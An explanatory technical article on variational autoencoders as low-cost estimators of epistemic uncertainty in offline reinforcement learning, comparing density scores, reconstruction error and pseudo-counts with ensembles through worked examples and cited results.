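# Variational autoencoders as cheap estimators of epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning, compared with ensembles

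## Why an agent needs to know what its data do not cover

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a next state s′. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

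In many settings an agent cannot learn by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where no clinic would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but an agent could learn from the treatment histories of past patients. Such records contain many examples of some state-action pairs, written (s, a), and none of others, and the agent makes its worst errors on the missing pairs. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called epistemic uncertainty. The usual way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of separate networks and compare their predictions. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a single model of which inputs are common in the data, is a candidate that needs less computation. An agent needs such an estimate because of the way it learns values.

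### The action-value function and its target

The action-value function Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With an accurate Q for the best policy, acting is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, on which many algorithms in this field build, estimates that function from transitions (s, a, r, s′), each the record of one step. For every transition it computes a target

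r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and it moves Q(s, a) towards that target. In large problems a neural network replaces the table of values. Where actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, a second network learns to output the maximising action.

The target thus contains an estimate from the function being trained, a practice called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping passes information about a reward back from the state where the agent earned it to the states that led there. It also requires a value for the pair (s′, a′), which may not be in the data. The data include s′, because some transition ended there, but a′ is chosen by maximizing over all actions, including those never tried in s′. *For SALE* (2023), a paper on learned representations of state-action pairs, calls the value of an absent pair "effectively a guess". Fujimoto,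 Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

### How one missing action spoils the rest

An agent moves through three states in a row, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In state 1, it can stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 2, or step forward to state 2 for no reward. In state 2, it can only step forward to state 3, also for no reward. In state 3, it can step forward for a reward of 1 or jump for a reward of 0, and either action ends the episode. The dataset contains all of these transitions except the jump, whose entry in the table of values happens to be initialised to 5.

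Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when some state-action pairs are missing from the data, Q-learning converges to the correct values for an altered environment. In that environment, every missing pair ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the pair's initial value estimate.

| State-action pair | In the data? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 3, jump | no | 0 | 5 |
| State 3, forward | yes | 1 | 1 |
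| State 2, forward | yes | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| State 1, forward | yes | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| State 1, stop | yes | 2 | 2 |

The data contain no jumps, so no transition corrects the estimated value of 5 for jumping. The target for stepping forward from state 2 is therefore 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5, and the target for stepping forward from state 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. The agent prefers 4.05 to the 2 it would get for stopping, so it walks forward, jumps and earns nothing. The data completely cover both actions in state 1, but the agent chooses wrongly between them because it overestimates the value of an untried action two steps later.

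The general form of this backward spread comes from Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the estimate after k rounds of updates and the true optimal value, and let δₖ(s, a) be the amount by which the estimate misses its own target in round k. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)],

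with the maximum over next actions and the average over next states. Training shrinks δ only where there are data. In the example δ falls to zero at every recorded pair, yet the error of 5 at the jump allows an error of up to 4.5 one step earlier (the actual one is 3.6).

Extrapolation error can make a value estimate too high or too low. If the estimate for the jump had started at −5, the agent would have ignored the jump and behaved perfectly. But taking the maximum selects the largest overestimate, so errors in both directions become a steady upward bias.

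Overestimating an untried action does more harm in a neural network than in a table, because updating a network's value for one state-action pair also changes its values for similar pairs. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the resulting feedback loop. The overestimate raises the training target for a recorded pair, and raising that pair's value towards the target also raises the value of the untried action, so the next target is higher still. Common networks also continue in roughly a straight line beyond their data, so a value that rises towards the edge of the recorded actions keeps rising past it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measures this effect by training the value function Q on recorded pairs alone and then finding the actions that maximise it. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the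 recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible magnitude, and the value-maximising actions averaged 0.95. Layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, lowered the second figure only to 0.94.

### Why interaction corrects the error and a fixed dataset does not

An online agent, which keeps acting while it learns, would soon discover the mistake in the example. It would jump, receive 0 and add that transition to its data. The estimated value of the jump would fall to 0, and later updates would bring the values of the two forward steps back to 0.9 and 0.81. Optimism about untried actions can even help such an agent, because it leads the agent to try them.

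Offline reinforcement learning removes this check. The agent learns from a fixed dataset, collected by a behaviour policy that is often unknown, and acts only after training ends. Kumar and colleagues showed the consequence when they trained soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on a fixed set of expert data for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Its returns were negative while its Q-values climbed to large positive numbers. The gap remained when they used more samples, which rules out ordinary overfitting.

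Fujimoto and colleagues ran a stricter comparison, in which two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data. The first agent collected the data over a million steps on the hopping robot and learned as it went. The second learned from that data without acting. It did much worse than the first in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this design on 57 Atari games. On four of the games, they also trained the passive agent on targets computed by the active agent's networks. The overestimation disappeared, yet the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the root cause is the network generalising wrongly about actions under-represented in its data. Consistent with this,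 the passive agent did better when the active one took more random actions. These results support measuring coverage, but they also suggest that lowering the target for unfamiliar actions cannot undo all the harm from poor coverage.

An agent can still make extrapolation errors when it interacts with its environment. *For SALE* reports such errors outside the purely offline setting when the value network receives a much higher-dimensional representation of each action. Untried actions lie further from the tried ones in that representation.

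Levine and colleagues sort the remedies into two groups. Policy constraints keep the agent close to the behaviour policy. Uncertainty-based methods estimate the epistemic uncertainty of Q and make the target more conservative where that uncertainty is high. *SMAC* (2026) adds methods that directly lower the values of unfamiliar actions, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing next actions with low uncertainty when forming the target. This last approach, like any uncertainty-based penalty, would fail if the uncertainty estimate were poor.

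### What a good uncertainty estimate has to do

An agent can fail to predict an outcome even when its data have no gaps. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the irreducible randomness of the environment. The uncertainty about the jump in the example is epistemic, because one trial would reveal its reward. Suppose instead that the last forward step gave a reward of 0 or 2 depending on a coin toss. That uncertainty is aleatoric, because even a million trials would not help predict the next toss. An offline agent should avoid the jump, but if it maximizes only average reward, it has no reason to avoid the coin toss, whose average reward it can learn from the data. An estimator that confuses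 the two kinds of uncertainty will steer the agent away from actions whose average reward it already knows.

Charpentier and colleagues derive two tests from this distinction. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent sees more of the same environment and be higher in environments very unlike the one the agent trained in. They check the second expectation by comparing the estimates in the training environment with those in altered ones, some of which give the agent completely random states.

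The first of two common measures in such tests is calibration, the agreement between estimated uncertainty and actual errors. If a model gives a 90 per cent interval for each prediction, about 90 per cent of the true values should fall inside. If it gives a standard deviation instead, predictions with a standard deviation of 2 should have a root-mean-square error of about 2. A model is overconfident if its errors exceed its estimated uncertainty.

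AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the inputs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. For example, if three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.9, the unfamiliar input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

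Multiplying every score by a hundred leaves the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration. A detector that only raises an alarm needs a good ranking and a sensible threshold. When an algorithm subtracts the score from a reward or a value as a penalty, the score must also be the right size relative to the possible error in Q, and a high AUROC is no evidence of that.

### The D4RL benchmark

Most comparisons of offline methods use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulated tasks. The tasks include running and hopping robots, a four-legged robot in a maze, a robotic hand that opens doors and hammers nails, a robot arm in a kitchen, and driving. A score is 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each running or hopping task comes with several datasets. The table lists the four main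 types for half-cheetah, with the scores that Fu and colleagues obtained from soft actor-critic trained without interaction and from plain imitation of the recorded actions.

| Dataset | Where the data come from | Transitions | Soft actor-critic, offline | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1,000,000 | 30.5 | 2.1 |
| medium | one policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 | −4.3 | 36.1 |
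| medium-replay | all experience gathered while training to the medium level | 101,000 | −2.4 | 38.4 |
| medium-expert | expert and weaker data in equal parts | 2,000,000 | 1.8 | 35.8 |

On three of the four datasets, an algorithm designed to maximise reward scored far below one that copied the actions in the data, and on two it did worse than acting at random. Its best result came from the random policy's data, which contained the worst behaviour. This fits the account above, because a random policy tries many kinds of action, so the algorithm has to guess about fewer of them, while a half-trained policy repeats a narrow range. Scores for the hopping robot follow the same order (11.3 on random data, 0.8 on medium), but those for a third robot, walker2d, do not (4.1 and 6.0), so coverage cannot be the only influence.

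Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL remains the default benchmark, although its original software is no longer maintained. They regenerated many of its tasks on current simulators, but not all the new scores are comparable with the old ones. In Minari's own walker2d datasets, for instance, the expert that defines a score of 100 collects 1.49 times as much reward as D4RL's.

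An offline agent has to recognise poorly covered state-action pairs without trying them. One way is to fit a density model, such as a VAE, to the recorded pairs and check whether each new pair is rare in the data. Another is to train several networks separately on the same task and check whether they disagree about the new pair. The two methods can give different results, because a rare pair may still be easy to predict, and networks trained on the same data may agree on the same mistake.

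## How a variational autoencoder scores a state-action pair

A VAE trained on the recorded pairs can score any pair x = (s, a), including one that the behaviour policy never produced. How well the score separates common pairs from rare ones depends on which quantity from the model the designer uses as the score, whether the model covers states, actions or both, and a few seemingly minor settings.

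### Latent variable, prior, decoder and encoder

The numbers in a state-action pair rarely vary independently. For example, a hopping robot's joint angles, speeds and motor torques all change with the phase of its hop, so a few hidden quantities may account for most of the variation. A VAE represents such quantities with a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that is not observed in the data.

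Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, treat each data point as the result of two random steps. The first draws z from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), usually a standard normal in every coordinate. The second draws x from a distribution p(x|z), whose mean a neural network, the decoder, computes from z. The density of x adds up all the ways of producing it:

p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz.

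The integral for p(x) has no closed-form solution because it contains a neural network. Averaging p(x|z) over draws of z from the prior would work in principle, but very few values of z could have produced any particular x, so nearly all the draws would add almost nothing to the estimate. The useful values are those likely under the exact posterior p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), but computing that posterior requires the unknown p(x).

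A second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior over z with a normal distribution q(z|x), called the approximate posterior. It takes x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate. The same encoder handles every input, so scoring a new pair needs no new optimisation. However, the encoder learns only from recorded pairs, so its approximation may be poor for other pairs.

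### Deriving the evidence lower bound

The derivation uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart two distributions are. KL(q‖p) is the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. All logarithms are natural.

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), a later tutorial by Kingma and Welling, starts from the fact that log p(x) does not depend on z, so averaging it over draws of z from q(z|x) leaves it unchanged. Since p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x) for every z,

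log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log p(z|x)],

where E is the average over those draws. Subtracting log q(z|x) and adding it back splits the average in two:

log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + E[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)].

The last average is the KL divergence between the approximate and the exact posterior. The one before it is the evidence lower bound, so

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

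The ELBO can never exceed the log density, and it falls short by exactly the encoder's error. It also contains nothing that the two networks and the prior cannot supply. Writing p(x, z) as p(z) p(x|z) gives the form that programs use:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction. If the decoder outputs a mean x̂(z) and adds normal noise of variance v to each of D coordinates, then log p(x|z) = −‖x − x̂(z)‖²/(2v) − (D/2) log(2πv). This is the negative squared error divided by twice the noise variance, plus a constant. The second term penalizes latent values that are unusual under the prior. For normal distributions, it equals ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over latent coordinates.

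Training adjusts both networks to raise the average ELBO over the dataset, which increases the density of recorded pairs and reduces the encoder's error at them. Random draws would normally block the gradient from reaching the encoder, so Kingma and Welling write each draw as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution that does not depend on the network. In their experiments, one draw per input was enough with batches of 100.

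### Three scores and what they cost

Reconstruction error is the score that takes the least compute, with one pass through each network. The encoder maps x to a mean μ, the decoder reconstructs x from μ, and the score is the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. A high error indicates that the input is unfamiliar.

The ELBO needs the same two passes and a little arithmetic for the KL term. A single random draw of z makes the score slightly noisy, and averaging over more draws requires more decoder passes. The encoder's error lowers the ELBO relative to the true log-likelihood, but this can change the ranking of inputs only if the size of the gap varies between them.

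Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, derived a tighter bound from the same two networks. Draw L latent values from q(z|x) and give each a weight

wₗ = p(x, zₗ) / q(zₗ|x).

The expected value of this weight under q is p(x), because q cancels and leaves the integral of p(x, z) over z. The score is the logarithm of the average weight over L draws, log[(w₁ + … + w_L)/L]. When L = 1, the score is a one-draw estimate of the ELBO.

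Averaging the weights before taking the logarithm tightens the bound. Suppose p(x) is 0.1 and each weight is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. With one draw, the expected score is the mean of log 0.02 and log 0.18, about −2.81. With two draws, it is about −2.56, which is closer to the true log density of −2.30. Burda and colleagues proved that an extra sample never loosens the bound, and that the bound converges to log p(x) if the weights are bounded.

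They also showed that the estimate rarely exceeds log p(x) by much. The probability that it does so by more than b is at most e⁻ᵇ, which is under 1 per cent for b = 5. No such limit applies to underestimates. Sampling noise will therefore rarely make an input look much more familiar than the model's density implies, but it can make a familiar input look unfamiliar. *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) showed that the estimate is equivalent to an ordinary ELBO with a more flexible approximate posterior. More samples thus compensate for a crude encoder, but they cannot correct a decoder that has learned the wrong density.

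Scoring each input takes one encoder pass and L decoder passes. Burda and colleagues used 5,000 samples to evaluate their models, so scoring a million state-action pairs their way would take five billion decoder passes. Graphics processors can run these in parallel, but the amount of arithmetic still grows in proportion to L. Practical detectors use far fewer samples. *Memorize Early, Then Query* (2026), an outlier-detection method, takes two. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used 500 to analyse trained policies but only one during training, because more did not improve the agent's results.

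### A linear example with exact densities

In a linear model every one of these quantities has an exact value. Let z be a single standard normal number, and let x = (z, z) plus independent noise of variance 0.1 in each coordinate. The data then form a narrow cigar along the diagonal, with variance 2.1 lengthwise and 0.1 across. The log density is

log p(x) = −1.06 − ½ [(x₁ + x₂)²/4.2 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.2].

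The exact posterior is normal too. The prior contributes a precision (one over the variance) of 1 and each coordinate contributes 10, so the posterior variance is 1/21 and its mean is 10(x₁ + x₂)/21. If the encoder outputs exactly these values, the ELBO equals the log density, and its two terms show what lowers each input's score.

| Input | Log density | Squared reconstruction error | Reconstruction term | KL term |
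|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.53 | 0.005 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| (5, 5) | −12.96 | 0.11 | −0.58 | 12.38 |
| (1, −1) | −11.06 | 2 | −10.01 | 1.05 |

The point (1, 1) is ordinary. The other two are very unlikely, for different reasons. The point (1, −1) lies off the diagonal, so no value of z can reproduce it and its reconstruction error is large. The point (5, 5) lies on the diagonal but far outside the data. The encoder maps it to z = 4.76 and the decoder turns that back into (4.76, 4.76), a close match. Only the KL term penalizes this point, because the prior almost never produces a z that large.

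Reconstruction error therefore barely distinguishes the least likely of the three inputs from ordinary data. That input's squared error is 0.11, close to the average of 0.105 for data drawn from this model, and about three in ten ordinary inputs have a larger error.

How a less accurate encoder changes the ELBO depends on where it errs. If its variance were 0.1 instead of 1/21 everywhere, every score would drop by 0.18 and the ranking would stay the same. But an encoder trained without inputs near (5, 5) might return a mean of 3 there. The ELBO would fall to about −45.6, and even an importance-weighted estimate with 5,000 samples would remain roughly 11 too low, because the samples would almost never land near 4.76. This error lowers the score of a pair that is in fact unfamiliar, but the same error at a well-covered pair would wrongly flag it as unfamiliar.

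### The blind spot of reconstruction error

The failure at (5, 5) is general. As its noise shrinks to zero, such a linear model becomes principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data onto the directions in which they vary most. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) revisit an old proof that PCA perfectly reconstructs every point in the plane of those directions, however far it is from the data. They extend the proof to linear autoencoders, which encode and decode without the probabilistic parts of a VAE. They also construct a small non-linear network with rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) that can reconstruct points arbitrarily far along the diagonal when all the data lie on one stretch of it.

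Their explanation for larger ReLU networks is that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network acts as a linear map there. Consistent with this, networks in experiments on two-dimensional datasets reconstructed some regions far outside the data better than much of the data itself. Networks with sigmoid units, which flatten out at large inputs, extrapolated less but still left a band of low reconstruction error between two separate clusters.

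Bouman and Heskes trained a network on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched its latent space for an artificial image that it would reconstruct too well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. Such blind spots appeared in only some runs, depending on the random initialisation and the choice of digits. Some vanished in one pass over the data and returned in the next.

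These examples were found by deliberate search in plain autoencoders, so they show that blind spots exist but not how often an agent would meet one. Scoring a VAE by reconstruction error alone gives no protection against them, because that score omits the KL term. Optimising a policy to maximise value minus a reconstruction penalty is also a form of search, and it would find blind spots where the value estimate is high and the error is low.

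### Joint, conditional and marginal densities

A VAE trained on whole pairs estimates the joint density p(s, a). A conditional VAE estimates p(a|s), how common an action is in a given state. Its encoder sees both the state and the action, its decoder receives the state alongside z and reproduces only the action, and the derivation of the ELBO carries over with s as a given in every term. A VAE trained on states alone estimates the marginal density p(s). The three are related by

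log p(s, a) = log p(s) + log p(a|s).

To see what each can flag, read the first coordinate of the linear example as the state and the second as the action.

| Pair (s, a) | Joint log density | Log density of the action given the state | Log density of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.53 | −0.11 | −1.42 |
| (5, 5) | −12.96 | −0.63 | −12.33 |
| (1, −1) | −11.06 | −9.64 | −1.42 |

The conditional density is low for (1, −1), where the action is unusual, but almost the same for (5, 5) and (1, 1), because 5 is a normal action in state 5. The marginal density is low for (5, 5), where the state is unusual, but identical for (1, 1) and (1, −1), which share a state. It would also not flag the untried jump in the earlier three-state example, because the dataset contains the state in which the jump is possible. The joint density is low for both unusual pairs, but its value doesn't show whether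 the state or the action is responsible. That distinction can matter because an agent can replace an unfamiliar action at once but has to travel out of an unfamiliar state.

A conditional density is also hard to estimate in rarely visited states, where a warning is needed. If a state occurs once in 10,000 transitions, the action recorded there has an estimated conditional probability of 1, although the state-action pair's joint frequency is 0.0001. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested tabular versions of several offline algorithms on small decision problems designed to expose this weakness. Algorithms that filtered actions by conditional probability alone found the best policy less often as the dataset grew from small to moderate size, because the larger datasets included rare transitions whose values the algorithms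 trusted. Their performance recovered with very large datasets.

Liu and colleagues instead filter by the joint density and set the value of any next state-action pair below the threshold to 0, the lowest value possible in their setting. For continuous control, they kept an existing algorithm that restricts actions with a conditional VAE and added a second VAE for states. They tested it on the hopping robot with 100,000 transitions from a noisy, near-optimal policy. Averaged over five runs, the original algorithm's performance improved and then collapsed, while the version with the state filter kept its gains. Only the state filter differed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the marginal density of states well, but it covers only one task and one dataset.

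Even an exact density does not measure coverage. Suppose the behaviour policy chose all six motor torques uniformly between −1 and 1 in one state, and in another added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to fixed torques. Every action in the first state has a conditional log density of −4.2. In the second state, an action two standard deviations from the mean in all six torques has a log density of −3.7, although the policy produces an action that far out only about once in 1,900 times. A single threshold between those values would reject every action in the first state, which the policy explored thoroughly, and accept an extreme action in the second.

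### Turning a score into a decision

A log density has no natural cut-off because its size depends on the number of coordinates and their units, and a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For discrete states and actions, Liu and colleagues set the threshold at n₀/n, where n is the number of transitions in the dataset and n₀ is the number of visits the designer considers enough. Requiring 10 visits in a dataset of 10,000 transitions gives a threshold of 0.001.

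For continuous data, their state filter computes the ELBO of every state in the training data and rejects any state that scores below the 2nd percentile. Only the order of the scores matters, so an error in the ELBO that is the same for all inputs has no effect. In the linear example, the 2nd percentile of the exact log density is about −5.0, a threshold that accepts (1, 1) and rejects (5, 5) and (1, −1). The matching threshold for reconstruction error, which 2 per cent of ordinary inputs exceed, is about 0.55. It accepts (5, 5) and even (10, 10), which has an error of 0.45 and a log density of −48.7.

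A percentile threshold fixes the share of recorded data that the filter rejects, here 2 per cent, whether or not those data should be rejected. The share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones. If the model overfits its training data, the filter will also reject somewhat more than 2 per cent of new inputs from the same source. The image models of Burda and colleagues gave training images average log densities 0.62 to 0.79 higher than test images on one dataset, and 2.39 to 2.65 higher on another. Computing the percentile on held-out pairs avoids this bias.

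Setting the threshold at a high percentile guards against bad extrapolation but discards useful data, while a threshold of zero restores the unfiltered algorithm. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring, after training, how often the filter accepts the learned policy's own actions in the recorded states, and lowering the threshold if it accepts too few.

### What the latent variance measures

The encoder's σ describes how uncertain an input's latent value remains once the input is observed, assuming the decoder is known. It doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, even though it comes from a Bayesian calculation and takes a separate value for each input.

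In the linear example, the exact posterior variance is 1/21 at (1, 1), (5, 5) and (1, −1), because two noisy readings of z determine it equally precisely whatever their values. More data would not reduce this variance. A million more examples could make the decoder's parameters almost certain, but each new input would still leave the same uncertainty about z because its coordinates would be just as noisy. The decoder's variance v is no better as a measure of ignorance, since it describes how widely data scatter around a reconstruction.

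Epistemic uncertainty about the model concerns the networks' weights θ. In Bayesian terms, it is a distribution p(θ|data) that narrows as the dataset grows. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* distinguishes this distribution from the posterior over latent values. Kingma and Welling derived a version of the VAE that approximates both posteriors but left experiments with it to future work. Ordinary training produces only one setting of the weights, so a standard VAE can indicate that a pair is rare under its fitted density but cannot estimate how much another, equally plausible fit would disagree. Using rarity as a sign of epistemic uncertainty is an extra assumption, which is reasonable to the extent that predictions are worse where data are scarce.

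### Input scaling, decoder variance and KL weight

Changing the units of a coordinate shifts an exact log density by the same amount for every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. For example, recording a distance in millimetres instead of metres lowers the log density by log 1,000, about 6.9. With reconstruction error, a change of units can alter the ranking because it changes how much each coordinate contributes. An error of 0.1 radians in a joint angle adds 0.01 to the squared error, but the same error in degrees adds about 33, which can outweigh the errors in all the other coordinates. The ELBO has the same problem if the decoder's variance stays fixed while the units change.

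The usual precaution is to rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. Wu and colleagues did this to the states in their locomotion datasets but not in their maze datasets. Even after rescaling, ordinary variation in how well a joint model fits the state can hide an unusual action, because the state can have more coordinates than the action. In half-cheetah, the state has 17 coordinates and the action has 6.

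The decoder's variance determines how much weight the ELBO's reconstruction term has relative to its KL term. The next table gives exact log densities for the same three inputs at different fixed values of the noise variance, with the rest of the linear model unchanged.

| Decoder variance | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.4 | −12.3 | −99.9 |
| 0.1 (correct) | −1.5 | −13.0 | −11.1 |
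| 1 | −2.7 | −10.7 | −3.4 |

If the decoder's variance is too small, the off-diagonal point scores as by far the most unusual, and the score behaves much like reconstruction error. The same point scores as nearly ordinary when the variance is too large. Kingma and Welling's decoder can output a variance along with its mean, so training can fit the variance where data exist.

Many programs leave the variance implicit and minimise squared error plus β times the KL term. Dividing that loss by β gives, apart from a constant, the negative ELBO of a decoder with variance β/2. Wu and colleagues use a KL weight of 0.5. If a program sums both terms over their coordinates, that weight corresponds to a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 on actions that range from −1 to 1. Averaging over coordinates instead gives a different variance, so the same β can correspond to different densities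 in different programs. Wu and colleagues' ablations vary other parts of the method, so they don't show how much this choice matters.

Changing the KL weight only at scoring time can also reorder the inputs. With the exact encoder and a decoder variance of 0.1, halving the KL term raises the score of (5, 5) from −13.0 to −6.8 and that of (1, −1) from −11.1 to −10.5, so the off-diagonal point becomes the less familiar of the two. A very large weight during training can instead cause posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for every input and the latent variable carries no information.

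## From density to counts and exploration bonuses

Low density can indicate epistemic uncertainty because it usually means few samples, and averages of few samples have large errors. An agent could divide the space of state-action pairs into small cells and estimate the mean reward in each cell from the n transitions it has there. If the rewards in a cell are independent draws with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimate is σ/√n. In a dataset of M transitions, a cell of probability p holds about n = Mp of them, so the error is roughly σ/√(Mp). With 10,000 transitions, a cell of probability 0.01 holds about 100 and has an error of about 0.1σ, while a cell of probability 0.0001 holds about one and has an error of about σ.

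For cells of equal size, p is proportional to the density, so the error doubles whenever the log density falls by log 4, or about 1.39. In the linear example, the log densities of (1, 1) and (5, 5) differ by 11.43, so the formula gives an error about 300 times larger at (5, 5). That figure isn't literal, because the formula doesn't apply to an empty cell, which has no average. With a million data points and cells 0.1 wide, the cell around (1, 1) would hold about 2,200 points and the cell around (5, 5) about 0.02, which in practice means none.

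Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) that most theoretical results on exploration depend on this square-root law. Algorithms based on it add an exploration bonus of β/√n to the reward, where β is a constant, so that the agent tries pairs it has rarely tried.

### What the argument assumes

The samples have to be independent. Consecutive transitions in an episode are often nearly identical, so 100 frames of a robot lying on its back contain much less information than 100 separate visits. The noise σ also has to be similar everywhere. One sample is enough to learn a deterministic reward, while a very noisy reward may take thousands, even when the input density is the same.

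Even when both conditions hold, σ/√n covers only the error in a pair's own reward and next states. In the three-state example, the data included the step forward from state 1, but its estimated value was wrong because of the untried jump two steps later.

The argument also ignores how well the predictor generalises between cells, since a neural network doesn't compute a separate average for each one. If the reward changes linearly with the state, a network may predict it well in an empty cell from data in distant ones. But if a robot's foot touches the floor at the boundary between two cells, thousands of samples on one side may do little to improve predictions on the other. A density model of the inputs would give the same scores in both cases. Density is therefore a better guide to error when the function is about equally hard to learn everywhere.

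### Deriving the pseudo-count

Exact counts are little use in large environments, where an agent rarely visits the same state twice and almost every count is zero. A density model can generalise, because training it on one game screen also raises the probability it assigns to similar screens. Bellemare and colleagues derived a way to turn these probabilities into a count.

Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to a state, and ρ′ the probability it gives to the same state after one more update on it. Now suppose that both came from counting, with an unknown count N out of an unknown total T:

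ρ = N/T and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(T + 1).

The first equation gives T = N/ρ. Substituting this into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For a state seen 10 times in 1,000 steps, ordinary counting gives ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 11/1001. The numerator, ρ(1 − ρ′), is 0.01 × 990/1001, and the denominator, ρ′ − ρ, is 990/1,001,000, so N = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which matches the actual count.

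The next table keeps ρ at 0.01 and changes only how far the update moves it.

| ρ′ | Pseudo-count N | Implied total T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 3.95 | 395 |
| 11/1001 (about 0.01099) | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.0101 | 99 | 9,899 |

A probability of 0.01 can therefore result from very different amounts of experience. The pseudo-count is an estimate of that amount, calculated from how much the probability rises after one more observation. The rise is large when the model has little data and small when it has a lot. If an update lowered the probability, the count would be negative, so Bellemare and colleagues require the model to be "learning-positive", meaning that ρ′ is never below ρ.

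The model's learning rate also has to fall at the right speed. A model might move each state's probability a fraction α of the way towards 1 when the state appears and towards 0 when it doesn't. If α is one over the number of steps, this is ordinary counting. If α is constant, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − α)/α. For ρ = 0.01 and α = 0.001 that is 9.99, whether the agent has taken a thousand steps or a million, although the true count rises from 10 to 10,000. Bellemare and colleagues show that even a model whose probabilities converge to the correct values can give pseudo-counts that shrink to a negligible fraction of the true counts. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which applied the method to a neural network, also notes that the theory needs a decaying learning rate.

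### How well pseudo-counts worked

Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting and moving up every 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for a completed crossing was almost zero at first and then grew roughly linearly with the number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had crossed 1,285 times and occupied its starting position about 140,000 times. The pseudo-count was higher for the starting position, as it should be, but both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them was also wrong.

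The order was enough to improve exploration. With a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero on the game, because it gives very few rewards.

Bellemare and colleagues also connected the pseudo-count N to information gain, a Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. Information gain is the KL divergence from an agent's beliefs about the right model before an observation to its beliefs afterwards. They proved that, for a mixture of learning-positive models, the information gain from a state is at most 1/N. When the pseudo-count is high, the agent would therefore learn little about the density of states from another visit. It may still be very uncertain about what its actions do there, and this is the uncertainty that matters for Q.

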